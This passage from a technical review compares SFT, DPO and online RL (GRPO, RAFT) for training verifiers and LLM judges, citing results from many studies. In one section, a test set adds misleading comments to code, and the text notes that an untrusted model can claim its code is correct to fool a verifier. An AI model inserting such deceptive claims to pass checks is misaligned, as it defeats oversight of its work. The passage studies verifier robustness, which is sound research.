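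The objection may still apply to training. DPO on verdicts raises the implicit reward of a whole rationale, so the reward depends on wording, as it does for solutions. A training step that makes "the bundle costs 16, so the solution is wrong" more likely could lower the probability of an equally good rationale worded differently. Razin and colleagues didn't test whether this harms the final verdict, because their generative verifiers used SFT and wrote no rationales. Bare verdicts carry little of this risk, because "Yes" and "No" both appear throughout the training data, and DPO on a single two-way label is nearly the same as SFT.

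The comparison by Zhang and colleagues has a similar limit, because all their generative verifiers were trained with SFT alone and all their DPO verifiers scored solutions by likelihood. Their results are a good reason to prefer written verdicts to likelihood scores, but they don't show whether DPO would improve a verifier that writes verdicts. Better evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who ran DPO on judgements, and from Gandhi and colleagues, who ran it on critiques and measured a gain over SFT alone.

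V-STaR's loss of solving ability may not carry over to a verifier trained on pairs of verdicts either. V-STaR's DPO pairs were solutions, so training directly changed the probabilities the model uses to generate solutions. Training on pairs of verdicts affects solving only indirectly, through shared weights. Solving ability may still matter for a generative verifier, because in many of its rationales it works out what a step should have been before comparing that with the solution.

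## Why supervised fine-tuning comes before preference optimisation

The recipe fine-tunes a verifier on correct verdicts and only then runs DPO on pairs. The usual argument for this order has four premises:

1. SFT teaches the output format and makes good verdicts common enough to sample.
2. DPO measures change from a reference model, so that model should already give the paired texts a reasonable probability.
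3. Wrong verdicts carry information that SFT throws away.
4. DPO is cheaper and simpler than online RL.

Premises 1 and 2 are reasons to do SFT at all. Premises 3 and 4 are reasons to follow it with DPO instead of stopping there or switching to RL. Several groups have trained judges with and without one of the stages, so most of this argument can be checked. These groups' positive and negative samples are always judgements of an answer from another source, not solutions.

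### Learning the format

Gandhi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that SFT teaches a model the required format. Their critic reads a coding agent's work so far and fills in a long form covering 12 kinds of error, the evidence for each, a way to recover, and general guidance. Before SFT, Qwen3-8B followed the format 43.4% of the time, and 19.3% of its critiques contained invented shell commands. After SFT on critiques written by Claude Opus 4.6, it followed the format 85.8% of the time, and none of its critiques contained invented commands.

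A judge that often breaks the format gives poor pairs. If the developer counts unreadable outputs as wrong, many pairs set a readable rationale against an unreadable one and mostly teach the format. If the developer drops unreadable outputs, fewer inputs yield a pair. Let $f$ be the share of readable outputs, $q$ the share of those with a correct verdict, and $n$ the number of independent samples. The chance of getting at least one readable correct verdict and one readable incorrect verdict is

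$$1 - (1-fq)^n - \big(1-f(1-q)\big)^n + (1-f)^n$$

With $q = 0.7$ and eight samples, raising $f$ from 0.434 to 0.858 raises this chance from 63% to 91%. Drawing 16 samples from the untrained model instead would give 89%. So when good verdicts are uncommon, SFT mostly reduces the number of samples needed. It becomes necessary when good verdicts are so rare that no practical number of samples would include one.

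After SFT, Gandhi and colleagues' critic was also still much worse than its teacher. In a sample of 132 critiques, the guidance was both correct and specific in 67% of the teacher's critiques and 29% of the critic's. That rate is still high enough for DPO, because ten independent samples would include at least one good critique about 97% of the time.

The effect on the agents was large. GPT-OSS-120B solved 20.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified alone and only 16.8% with an untrained 4-billion-parameter critic. It solved 31.2% with the same critic after SFT and 34.8% after DPO. Across the six agents, DPO improved on SFT by 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points, or 3 to 25 of the 500 tasks. The smallest gains could easily be due to chance, although all six were positive. The 4-billion-parameter critic with DPO also beat an 8-billion-parameter critic with SFT alone for four of the six agents.

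These results support training in two stages, but neither stage used outcome labels. Claude Opus 4.6, the teacher, chose the best and worst critique for each DPO pair, so the second stage trained the critic further on the teacher's judgement. For the SFT data, Gandhi and colleagues removed malformed critiques but kept those from failed attempts, reasoning that success depends more on the agent than on the critic.

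Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) used SFT more narrowly in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge, EvalPlanner, writes a plan for evaluating two responses, carries it out, and then names the better response. To collect training data, they gave an ordinary Llama model one prompt for plans and another for executions. They then fine-tuned the model on one randomly chosen correct judgement per instruction, which taught it to produce the whole sequence from a single standard prompt.

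The pairs for EvalPlanner's first round of DPO came from the original Llama model, before any SFT. Careful prompting had already made good judgements common enough to sample, so that half of premise 1 didn't apply, but SFT was still useful for the format.

### Starting from a suitable reference model

Premise 2 follows from the formula for the policy that best trades off reward against the KL penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, that policy's odds of writing a correct judgement are about 22,000 times the reference model's. If the reference model writes a correct judgement once in a million attempts, the best policy does so only 2% of the time. If SFT first raises the reference model's rate to one in a hundred, the best policy's rate is 99.6%. DPO on outcome labels can exceed this limit because the labels are always consistent, but a short run is unlikely to make up for a reference model that very rarely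 writes correct judgements.

A judgement sampled from the reference model usually meets this condition already. SFT is needed to meet it only when the chosen texts come from somewhere else, such as a stronger model or a prompt that included the answer.

Training on another model's rationales can lower accuracy, though. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to pick the better of two chat responses, using labels from AI ratings. Before this training, the model chose correctly on 67.8% of held-out pairs from UltraFeedback and 77.8% of pairs in RewardBench. One round of SFT on GPT-4's rationales lowered these figures to 62.9% and 69.6%. One round on Llama's own correct rationales instead gave 68.6% and 77.3%.

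The GPT-4 rationales were more useful as a first stage than as the whole of training. When Mahan and colleagues trained on them first and then ran two rounds of SFT on the model's own samples, accuracy rose to 71.7% and 78.3%, better than three rounds on its own samples alone. This suggests that another model's rationales can prepare a model to learn from its own. But when the first rationales came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, RewardBench accuracy fell from 77.1% to 63.4% over the next two rounds.

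### What the wrong verdicts add

In their main experiment, Mahan and colleagues compare training with and without rationales that end in the wrong verdict. STaR-SFT fine-tunes the model only on its own rationales that end in the right verdict. STaR-DPO trains it on pairs of rationales, where the rejected one ends in the wrong verdict. In a third method, rationalised SFT, they tell a model which response won, ask it to explain why, and train the judge on the explanation, leaving the winner out of the prompt.

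They ran all three on UltraFeedback and again on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning problems in mathematics, code and logic. The table gives accuracy in per cent after three rounds, taking the majority verdict of 32 samples:

| Training | UltraFeedback, held out | RewardBench, after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract, held out | RewardBench, after UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 77.8 |
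| STaR-SFT | 67.4 | 77.1 | 80.1 | 72.0 |
| STaR-DPO | 73.6 | 82.6 | 90.2 | 79.2 |
| Rationalised SFT | 73.2 | 69.5 | 90.8 | 58.2 |

STaR-DPO beat STaR-SFT everywhere, as premise 3 predicts. But rationalised SFT is evidence against the premise, because it matched DPO on held-out data from both training sets without using any wrong verdicts. The hint gives it a correct rationale for every item, including those the model always gets wrong, which an outcome filter would drop. So correct examples can give the model at least some of the practice on its mistakes that it would get from wrong ones.

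But rationalised SFT did much worse on RewardBench, scoring 8 points below the untrained model in one case and 20 in the other. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the explanations were too unlike the model's own writing, so it learned to produce them for familiar inputs but judged new ones poorly.

The learning rate may be a simpler explanation. Rationalised SFT used a rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, 20 times the rate for STaR-SFT and STaR-DPO. A higher rate changes the model more, and this alone could produce both the better fit and the loss of general ability. The difference in rates also weakens the case for negative examples, because STaR-SFT may have been undertrained at the lower rate, which would explain why it hardly changed on UltraFeedback. Yu and colleagues also used $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT and kept $10^{-6}$ for DPO. Running STaR-SFT at the higher rate would help settle both questions.

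Negative examples also matter less when the model writes no rationale. Mahan and colleagues' SFT on bare verdicts reached 73 to 74% on UltraFeedback, level with STaR-DPO. This is expected, since DPO and SFT are nearly equivalent on a two-way label. EvalPlanner's results fit this too. SFT on bare verdicts gave 86.2% on RewardBench, and adding plans and executions to the SFT data gave only 86.8%. The larger gain from long judgements came after DPO, which raised accuracy to 90.5%.

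### Pairs aimed at the verdict

The largest of these experiments is by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*. They trained a family of judges called SFR-Judge, with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters, on 680,000 preference pairs. The labels came from human and model annotations of many kinds, so only some resemble outcome labels. There were three types of pair:

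- **Critique and verdict, 70% of the pairs.** Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 20 judgements of each input. Those whose verdict matched the label became chosen texts, and the others became rejected ones.
- **Verdict alone, 15%.** These are the same pairs with the critique removed.
- **Response deduction, 15%.** The judge reads a correct evaluation and tries to reconstruct the response it describes. The chosen text is the real response, and the rejected text is a reconstruction by a smaller Llama model.

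The pairs without critiques are included because few tokens in a critique determine the verdict. One example critique contains a statement that both responses follow the instruction, a description of each, and a preference for B because of its extra detail. A critique favouring A could contain most of the same sentences. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so changes to either the general phrasing or the verdict can lower the loss. When the pair is just "B" against "A", all of the training signal applies to the verdict.

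Wang, Xu and colleagues tested this by leaving out one type of training pair at a time. The 8-billion-parameter judge trained on all types averaged 80.9% on seven benchmarks of response pairs. When trained without the bare verdicts, it averaged 76.3%, even when it wrote critiques at test time. When trained without response deduction, it averaged 80.3%, so that task contributed little.

The study also compared SFT alone with SFT and DPO together, as did Yu and colleagues and Saha and colleagues. Accuracy is in per cent:

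| Study | Test | Instruction-tuned model | SFT only | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues, 8B | Seven pairwise benchmarks | 71.3 | 73.2 | 80.9 |
| Saha and colleagues, 70B | RewardBench | 84.0 | 86.8 | 90.5 |
| Yu and colleagues, 32B | RewardBench | 87.0 | 87.7 | 92.7 |

In every row, adding DPO brought a larger gain than SFT alone. DPO usually came with other changes, so the wrong verdicts don't account for all of that gain. Yu and colleagues used the easier comparisons for SFT and the harder ones for DPO. Saha and colleagues used one judgement per instruction for SFT and many for DPO. A cleaner test would run SFT on exactly the chosen texts from the DPO pairs. SFR-Judge's comparison is probably the closest to this.

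How much each stage contributes also depends on the type of task. When SFR-Judge rated single responses on a scale, the correlation with reference ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.66 with SFT and to 0.68 with DPO added. SFT produced most of this gain, perhaps because using a rating scale consistently is largely a matter of convention.

SFT can also fail because its positive examples are bad. In a pilot for *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own outcome-filtered rationales made it a worse judge. They blamed errors building up across the unchecked steps of long rationales. They then split each judgement into a criterion, a scoring guide and a pair of scores, and kept only judgements that agreed with both the label and the majority of repeated attempts. With this stricter filter,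 SFT improved on their starting model by 2.8 points, and they report an improvement of 3.8 points with DPO. Some of SFT's weakness in other studies may therefore come from poor filtering, which DPO on the same samples would only partly correct.

### The argument from cost

Wang, Xu and colleagues call DPO a stable and efficient middle ground between SFT and online RL. DPO is more efficient than online RL mainly because it requires less sampling. A developer can generate all the judgements and compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, then make several passes over the same pairs. Online RL needs new judgements from the current model throughout training, and each one may be hundreds or thousands of tokens long.

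DPO's other advantage is that it needs no separate reward model. This matters little here, because RL with outcome labels doesn't need a learned reward model either: simple code can compare each verdict with its label.

DPO can take a lot of computation. EvalPlanner needed 40 judgements per instruction, from five plans each executed eight times. Gandhi and colleagues had enough computing resources to run DPO only on their smaller critic. DPO's low cost also wouldn't be a reason to run SFT first, since a developer could save money by running DPO alone.

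### Does SFT need its own stage?

SFR-Judge had no separate SFT stage. Wang, Xu and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models and trained on both losses at once:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log p_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)}{|x| + |y^{+}|}\right] + L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)$$

Here $|x|$ and $|y^{+}|$ are the lengths of the input and the chosen text in tokens. Their reason for adding the SFT term is that DPO only trains the model to raise the probability of the chosen text relative to the rejected one. A judgement with the right verdict is close to an ideal output, so it also makes sense to raise its probability directly. This helps keep the probability of chosen texts from falling during DPO.

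This is a problem for the strict version of premise 2. The reference model was the untouched instruction-tuned model, and a separate Llama model wrote the critiques for the 8- and 12-billion-parameter judges. Training still worked well. The 12-billion-parameter judge, which came from a different model family than the critiques, averaged 81.5% on the pairwise benchmarks, slightly more than the 8-billion-parameter judge. However, the study included no judge trained with DPO alone, so we can't tell from it whether the SFT term was necessary.

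Yu and colleagues come closer to testing whether SFT can be skipped. They trained a pretrained Qwen2.5-32B model with SFT and then DPO, and it scored 92.7% on RewardBench. The instruction-tuned version of the same model, trained directly with DPO, scored 91.8%. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about half a point from sampling alone, and the 0.9-point difference is weak evidence that the SFT stage helps.

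Even the judge that skipped SFT probably benefited from it indirectly. Yu and colleagues' DPO loss included an SFT term with a weight of 0.2, and both judges appear to have used the same pool of pairs, which the fine-tuned model had written. An instruction-tuned model has also already had a lot of SFT on other tasks, so the comparison only tests the effect of adding SFT on judging.

STaR-DPO is better evidence that an instruction-tuned model can go straight to DPO. Mahan and colleagues used either SFT or DPO, not both, so their best judge had no SFT stage on judging and no SFT term in its loss. They set $\beta$ to 1, ten times the common value, so the gradient on each pair shrank after a much smaller change from the reference model. This may have made it safer to leave out SFT.

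Feng and Yang varied how long SFT lasted before DPO began. GPT-2's accuracy at recognising questions with the same meaning was 89.77% when DPO followed three epochs of SFT and 90.05% when it followed nine, compared with 89.87% for SFT alone. The best result beat SFT by about 70 of 40,000 question pairs, in single runs, with the best epoch chosen on the same pairs used to measure accuracy. DPO helped more with LoRA, raising accuracy from 87.70% to 88.48%.

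Little of this applies to a verifier that writes rationales, because the outputs in Feng and Yang's experiment were single labels. The experiment also can't test premise 2, because its loss has no reference model.

A further experiment with SFR-Judge shows that the starting model can matter a great deal. Wang, Xu and colleagues ran DPO on 12,500 examples about whether a response is faithful to a supplied document. The judge trained from SFR-Judge-8B scored 55.6% on a difficult benchmark of such cases, while the best one trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 45.2%. Earlier training in judging added about 10 points, but that training included DPO as well as SFT, and SFR-Judge may have been ahead before the new training began.

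Together these results support the claim that the model should be able to judge competently in the required format before or during DPO. This is weaker than the usual claim that SFT should come first. A separate SFT stage is one way to achieve this competence, and the obvious one for a model with no instruction tuning. Another is to add an SFT term to the DPO loss. None of these studies tested DPO followed by SFT, so they don't directly compare the two orders.

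### When the model already reasons

Newer models often reason at length before answering, which can make SFT on rationales unnecessary. If such a model reliably ends with a readable verdict, and its samples for one input include both right and wrong verdicts, a developer can form preference pairs immediately. The samples come from the model itself, so they also have a reasonable probability under the reference model.

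A model that can reason won't necessarily produce the right format. Qwen3-8B, which was released with a reasoning mode, failed to follow Gandhi and colleagues' format more than half the time. Choosing "A" or "B" after an explanation is a familiar task for most instruction-tuned models, but filling in 12 error categories is not. A developer can check whether a model follows the required format by sampling a few hundred judgements and counting the readable ones.

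SFT may even harm a model that reasons well if the target rationales come from a model that reasons differently. The drop after training on GPT-4's rationales suggests this risk, although that judge was an ordinary chat model. The targets also need to suit the student's ability. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a critic, helped agents more when it could suggest exact commands. But Gandhi and colleagues' small critics did slightly better after SFT on critiques with only general guidance, by 1.2 points (six tasks) for one of the two agents tested and 0.6 points (three tasks) for the other.

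### Does SFT narrow the samples?

Successful SFT can leave fewer pairs for DPO, because inputs that the verifier nearly always judges correctly yield few of them. If SFT raises accuracy on an input from 70% to 95%, the chance that eight independent samples include both right and wrong verdicts falls from 94% to 34%. This is harmless if the verifier has learned to judge the input correctly. But SFT can also make a verifier repeat the same wrong verdict, and then the input yields no pairs even though they are most needed there.

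Cobbe and colleagues' generator showed a similar narrowing in its solutions. For judges, majority voting gives an indirect measure of narrowing, since a judge that always gives the same verdict on a pair gains nothing from a vote. After three rounds on UltraInteract, voting over 32 samples added 4.7 points to STaR-DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs, 2.0 to STaR-SFT's and only 0.4 to rationalised SFT's. This suggests that rationalised SFT had made the verdicts on each pair nearly uniform. On UltraFeedback, however, rationalised SFT gained 2.0 points from voting, more than either of the others, so SFT doesn't always have this effect.

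Developers can limit the problem by choosing inputs carefully. Yu and colleagues chose harder comparisons for DPO, which helps because these are more likely to produce mixed verdicts. Liang and colleagues ran DPO only on samples where the fine-tuned model and the original disagreed, which removed about 70% of the data. Feng and Yang tried using separate inputs for SFT and DPO on a different task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets. DPO improved a text-overlap score by 0.19 points with sonnets already used for SFT and by 0.28 with new ones. Scores varied by about as much between random seeds, so this doesn't show that separate inputs help.

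EvalPlanner's first round avoided the narrowing because its pairs came from the model before SFT. For the second round, EvalPlanner drew new judgements from the model produced by the first round of DPO. One round of training on 5,000 response pairs gave 92.3% on RewardBench, and one round on all 22,000 gave 92.5%. Splitting the 22,000 into a round of 5,000 and a round of 17,000 gave 93.9%. The extra data added only 0.2 points until an improved model wrote the judgements, so the first round of DPO prepared the model for the second much as SFT is supposed to prepare it for the first.

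## Offline preference pairs compared with online reinforcement learning

DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, even as the verifier's mistakes change. Suppose a verifier checking a problem about Tim's streaming bill learns to charge him for both services in the bundle, but then starts counting Netflix twice and rejecting correct solutions. If no pair contains that new mistake, DPO has no example to correct it with. Online reinforcement learning can correct it because it samples new verdicts from the current verifier throughout training and rewards those that match the outcome label.

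### Rewarding a group of verdicts

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each verdict with others on the same input. Take the earlier eight verdicts on Tim's 42-dollar solution, three of them "No" and five "Yes". Each "No" earns a reward of 1 and each "Yes" earns 0, so the mean is $\mu = 0.375$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma = 0.484$. GRPO turns each reward $r_j$ into an advantage:

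$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Each "No" gets an advantage of 1.29 and each "Yes" gets −0.77. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the three correct samples and lowers it in the five incorrect ones, in proportion to these numbers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, write the quantity to maximise as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_j|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_j|}\min\Big(\rho_{j,t}A_j,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{j,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_j\Big)\right]$$

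Here $G$ is the group size and $|y_j|$ is the length of sample $j$. The ratio $\rho_{j,t}$ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the sample. Clipping removes any gain in the objective from moving a token's probability beyond a set limit. Clipping only matters when the developer makes several updates on the same samples, because the ratio is 1 at the first update.

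If $k$ of the $G$ verdicts are correct, their advantages in GRPO sum to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$, and those of the incorrect verdicts sum to $-\sqrt{k(G-k)}$. For DPO, pairing each correct verdict with each incorrect one gives $k(G-k)$ pairs. With eight samples, an input the verifier gets right four times has 2.3 times as much weight in DPO as one it gets right once (16 pairs against 7), but only 1.5 times as much in GRPO. Neither method learns from an input when all eight verdicts agree.

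Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) also draws new verdicts as training proceeds, but it applies the SFT loss to only the correct ones and discards the rest. On Tim's problem, it would train on the three "No" verdicts and ignore the five "Yes" verdicts.

Learning from wrong verdicts, which GRPO does and RAFT does not, should mainly make training steadier. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own samples, so subtracting a constant from every reward reduces noise without changing the average update for an input. If seven of eight verdicts are correct, RAFT raises the probability of seven texts that the verifier would mostly have written anyway, while GRPO raises their probability slightly and sharply lowers that of the eighth.

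### A controlled comparison on code

The most thorough comparison for verifiers is Aletheia, in which the verifier picks the one correct program from a short list. Venkatkrishna and colleagues used distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which had already learned to reason at length before answering. Every method ran for 781 updates, about one pass over 50,000 lists of programs.

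GRPO drew 16 judgements per list and also gave a reward of −1 for a broken format. For DPO, the researchers sampled 100 judgements per list in advance and took the wrong ones in equal shares from models of the three sizes. They didn't run SFT before DPO, so this comparison doesn't test the full recipe. SFT alone was a separate baseline.

The table gives the percentage of lists on which the verifier named the correct program, averaged over four test sets. Random choice scores 32%.

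| Training | New samples | Wrong verdicts | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | Dollars per update, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | no | no | 18.7 | 39.9 | 58.6 | not given |
| DPO | no | yes | 21.1 | 55.9 | 73.9 | 7.09 |
| RAFT | yes | no | 32.3 | 52.7 | 67.2 | 12.91 |
| GRPO | yes | yes | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 | 36.99 |

GRPO outperformed DPO at every model size, by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 9.2 at 7 billion and 6.7 at 14 billion. The conclusion that new samples matter less as verifiers grow is based on this narrowing gap.

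That conclusion depends heavily on the smallest model, which gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time after DPO. The rest of its outputs, most of which ran on without ending, count as wrong in the accuracy measure. Dividing accuracy by the share of readable verdicts gives the accuracy among readable verdicts alone, which was about 49% for the small DPO verifier and 45% for GRPO. The figures are 59% and 70% at 7 billion parameters, and 74% and 84% at 14 billion. The small model may have finished mainly on easy lists, so its 49% probably overstates its ability. But between the two larger sizes, where nearly all verdicts were readable, DPO's deficit hardly shrank.

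The study's other measure is a proxy for the verifier's usefulness as an RL reward, where the order of all the candidates matters. The verifier compares every pair of programs in a list, and Kendall's tau measures how well the resulting order matches the programs' test results. A perfect order scores 100 and an uninformative one scores 0. The calculation excludes unreadable verdicts. GRPO again led DPO, by 5.6 points at the smallest size, 12.4 at the middle one and 10.5 at the largest.

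Venkatkrishna and colleagues attribute the small model's endless outputs to its limited capacity, since the larger models learned from the same DPO data without trouble. GRPO also had an advantage here because it samples the verifier's current outputs and penalises any rambling, whereas DPO trains only on pairs collected beforehand.

Judging by the gap between RAFT and GRPO, leaving wrong verdicts out of training lowered scores by about 12.6 points at all three model sizes. At 1.5 billion parameters, unreadable outputs again account for nearly all of the loss, because RAFT can only exclude them from its training data, not penalise them. At 14 billion, 97% of RAFT's verdicts were readable, so most of the loss came from less accurate verdicts. At the larger sizes, RAFT's reward levelled off or fell during training while GRPO's kept rising, which fits the idea that including wrong verdicts stabilises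 training.

RAFT was also sensitive to how many correct samples each list contributed. Training the largest model on every correct sample gave 51.2%, because most of the samples came from easy lists. Keeping at most five correct samples per list raised this to 67.2%, the figure in the table.

### Stronger generators, near misses and misleading comments

All four test sets use programming problems that don't appear in training. One otherwise resembles the training data. Another contains programs by larger generators, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama instead of the 8-billion one. The third consists of the harder lists, whose wrong programs are near misses. The fourth adds misleading edits, for example a claim that a wrong program is the official reference solution, or comments in the right program describing an error that isn't there. At 14 billion parameters, accuracy was:

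| Test set | DPO | RAFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 82.6 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| Stronger generators | 74.4 | 66.0 | 83.7 |
| Near misses | 67.6 | 65.2 | 66.8 |
| Misleading edits | 71.1 | 62.0 | 83.7 |

The DPO verifier lost 11.5 points on the misleading edits, while the GRPO verifier lost only 4.4. This is the most worrying difference for anyone using a DPO verifier on code from an untrusted model, because such a model can easily write that its code is correct.

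The two methods were about equal on near misses, where long reasoning mattered much more. A GRPO verifier that started from an ordinary chat model and wrote short rationales scored 44.2% on near misses. It averaged 54.3% over the four sets, compared with 80.5% for the verifier that reasoned at length.

### Cost and practical use

At 14 billion parameters, DPO cost about a fifth as much as GRPO, roughly $5,500 compared with $28,900 over 781 updates, based on the prices in the table. At 1.5 billion parameters, the saving was small, with DPO costing $5.95 per update and GRPO $7.81, because the cost of DPO includes creating the preference pairs.

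A developer with a fixed training budget may gain more from using a larger model than from using a better algorithm. The 14-billion-parameter verifier trained with DPO scored 8.8 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter one trained with GRPO, and cost less than half as much per update ($7.09 against $15.10). But the larger verifier is more expensive to run, which could cancel the saving if it has to judge millions of answers.

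The differences also shrank in a more realistic test. A 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote 16 solutions to each of 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and each verifier chose one solution per problem. Random choice solved 15.6% of the problems, and perfect choice would have solved 26.2%. The largest verifier reached 24.8% with GRPO and 23.8% with DPO, a difference of about 11 problems. The 7-billion-parameter verifiers differed by one problem. Differences this small could be due to chance, and large ones were hardly possible because the coding model wrote correct solutions to so few of the problems.

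Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained each verifier only once, so their error bars cover variation from the choice of test items but not variation between training runs. They repeated the main comparisons on one model from another family, Olmo3-7B. GRPO again scored highest, at 76.1%, but this time RAFT scored slightly higher than DPO. Nearly all the models had already learned to reason before verifier training, and all the training data came from programming contests, so the results may not carry over to ordinary chat models or to other subjects.

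### Judges of chat responses

The advantage of online training looks smaller for judges that compare two chat responses. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) started with SFT on 707 rationales written by DeepSeek-R1, then trained the same judge either offline or online on human preferences. On RewardBench, online GRPO beat the offline method by 84.1% to 83.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and by 85.3% to 83.3% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

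The small SFT stage mattered more than the choice between offline and online training. Without it, the Llama judge scored 79.1% offline and 80.8% online. Online training can also do worse than offline training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older online algorithm that trains a second model to predict rewards, reached 73.2% and 79.8% on the two judges, well below the offline method.

Unlike ordinary DPO, Huang and colleagues' offline method uses a second model, trained to write a rationale for whichever verdict it is given. For each input, this model writes a rationale for the verdict the judge did not reach. Every input therefore yields a pair with one right and one wrong verdict, even if the judge would always give the same verdict. The drawback is that half of the rationales come from a model that was told what to conclude. The loss also included an SFT term, and removing it lowered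 accuracy by 2.0 points on Llama and 0.8 on Qwen.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference with J1, a family of judges from Meta. They trained the judges with GRPO on the same 22,000 response pairs that had been used to train EvalPlanner with two rounds of DPO. Averaged over six test scores, the GRPO judges scored 5.6 points higher than the DPO judges at 8 billion parameters and 1.8 points higher at 70 billion. The difference was largest on JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons, where the smaller J1 judge scored 42.0% against EvalPlanner's 30.2%.

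Some of that lead came from the training data. J1 trained on each pair of responses in both orders, which helps because JudgeBench counts a verdict only if it holds when the responses are swapped. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained on only one random order per pair, the score fell to 36.6%, which left about half of the original lead.

Another of their experiments suggests how much scores can vary by chance. They trained one judge with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and another with an added negative reward for an incorrect one. In the usual form of GRPO, both schemes should give the same advantages when all the verdicts in a group are readable, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Yet the two judges' scores differed by 6.3 points on FollowBenchEval, a small test of instruction-following, and by 2.6 on RM-Bench. Leads of two or three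 points in single runs, including Think-J's, therefore aren't strong evidence.

Online RL lets developers reward behaviour that is awkward to express as preference pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded a judge only when it was right with the two answers shown in either order. This raised the share of comparisons it got right in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9% on a test of answers with known correctness.

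### SFT followed by reinforcement learning

Developers can also keep the SFT stage and replace only DPO. *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) does this for a 30-billion-parameter verifier that reads the full record of a coding agent's work and decides whether the agent solved the task. For the SFT stage, GPT-5.5 compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote rationales for about 10,000 of them. Hu and Chong then used GRPO to train the verifier on the other 91% of the data, which had only test results as labels.

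Accuracy rose from 57% to 66% after SFT and 78% after RL. A verifier that always answered "Yes" would also have scored 66%, because 66% of the test attempts were successful. But SFT did improve the detection of failures. The untrained model recognised only 51 of the 14,704 failures, and nearly a tenth of its answers were unreadable. After SFT, every answer was readable and the verifier caught 62% of failures, though its acceptance of successes fell to 67%. RL raised acceptance of successes to 85% and left the detection of failures nearly unchanged, at 64%.

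SFT trained the verifier to use both verdicts, and RL made it more accurate. On one of the three test data sources, however, even the final verifier scored only 62%, while always answering "Yes" would have scored 68%.

RL took about 533 hours on 128 chips, while SFT took about 15 hours on 128 chips of an older type. RL covered roughly ten times as much data, so the comparison overstates the difference per example, but RL still accounted for most of the training cost. Hu and Chong didn't try DPO on the same data. They also leave open whether RL would have worked without SFT.

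### What learning to verify does to solving

V-STaR's verifier got worse at solving problems during DPO because its preference pairs consisted of solutions. Training on verdicts seems to have a different effect, at least with GRPO. Chen and colleagues trained one copy of each model to solve maths problems and another only to judge its own solutions. The second copy still wrote solutions during training but was rewarded only for correct verdicts. The researchers balanced the numbers of right and wrong solutions and dropped problems on which every solution was wrong.

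The table gives average accuracy on six sets of maths problems, and accuracy at judging another model's solutions:

| Model size | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to verify | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

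The models trained only to verify were about as good at solving problems as the ones trained to solve them, and the 7-billion-parameter verifier used a quarter as many tokens. Training on solving did much less to improve verification, and it made the middle model worse at verifying. Alternating between the two kinds of training improved solving by 0.9 to 2.5 points over training on solving alone.

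Although the averages are similar, training to verify sometimes gave worse results than training to solve. On the 2025 problems from AIME, a hard maths competition, the largest model solved 18.1% after training to solve and 11.7% after training to verify. The similar averages are also less surprising if neither kind of training adds much. With majority voting on MATH500, the smallest model scored 52.2% before either kind of training, 54.2% after learning to solve and 55.2% after learning to verify. Nobody has run this experiment with DPO on verdicts, so it's unclear whether a verifier trained that way would keep its solving ability.

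### Repeating DPO with new pairs

Iterated DPO lies between the two approaches. The developer samples verdicts from the current verifier, forms preference pairs, and runs DPO. The new verifier then generates the next batch of verdicts and serves as the next reference model. The pairs stay closer to the verifier's current mistakes than a fixed set would, and sampling in a few large batches is simpler than sampling at every update.

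Changing the reference model loosens the limit on drift. If each round reached the best compromise between the reward $r$ and the KL penalty, then after $K$ rounds the verifier would be

$$p_K(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\,e^{K\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the original reference model. Three rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ therefore allow as much change as one round with $\beta = 0.033$. A developer who wants new samples without the extra drift can keep the original reference model throughout.

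EvalPlanner improved with a second round, but when Huang and colleagues ran three rounds, accuracy improved on only one of two datasets. It rose from 77.3% to 78.9% on that dataset, and on the other it fell from 83.2% to 82.5% before returning to 83.2%.

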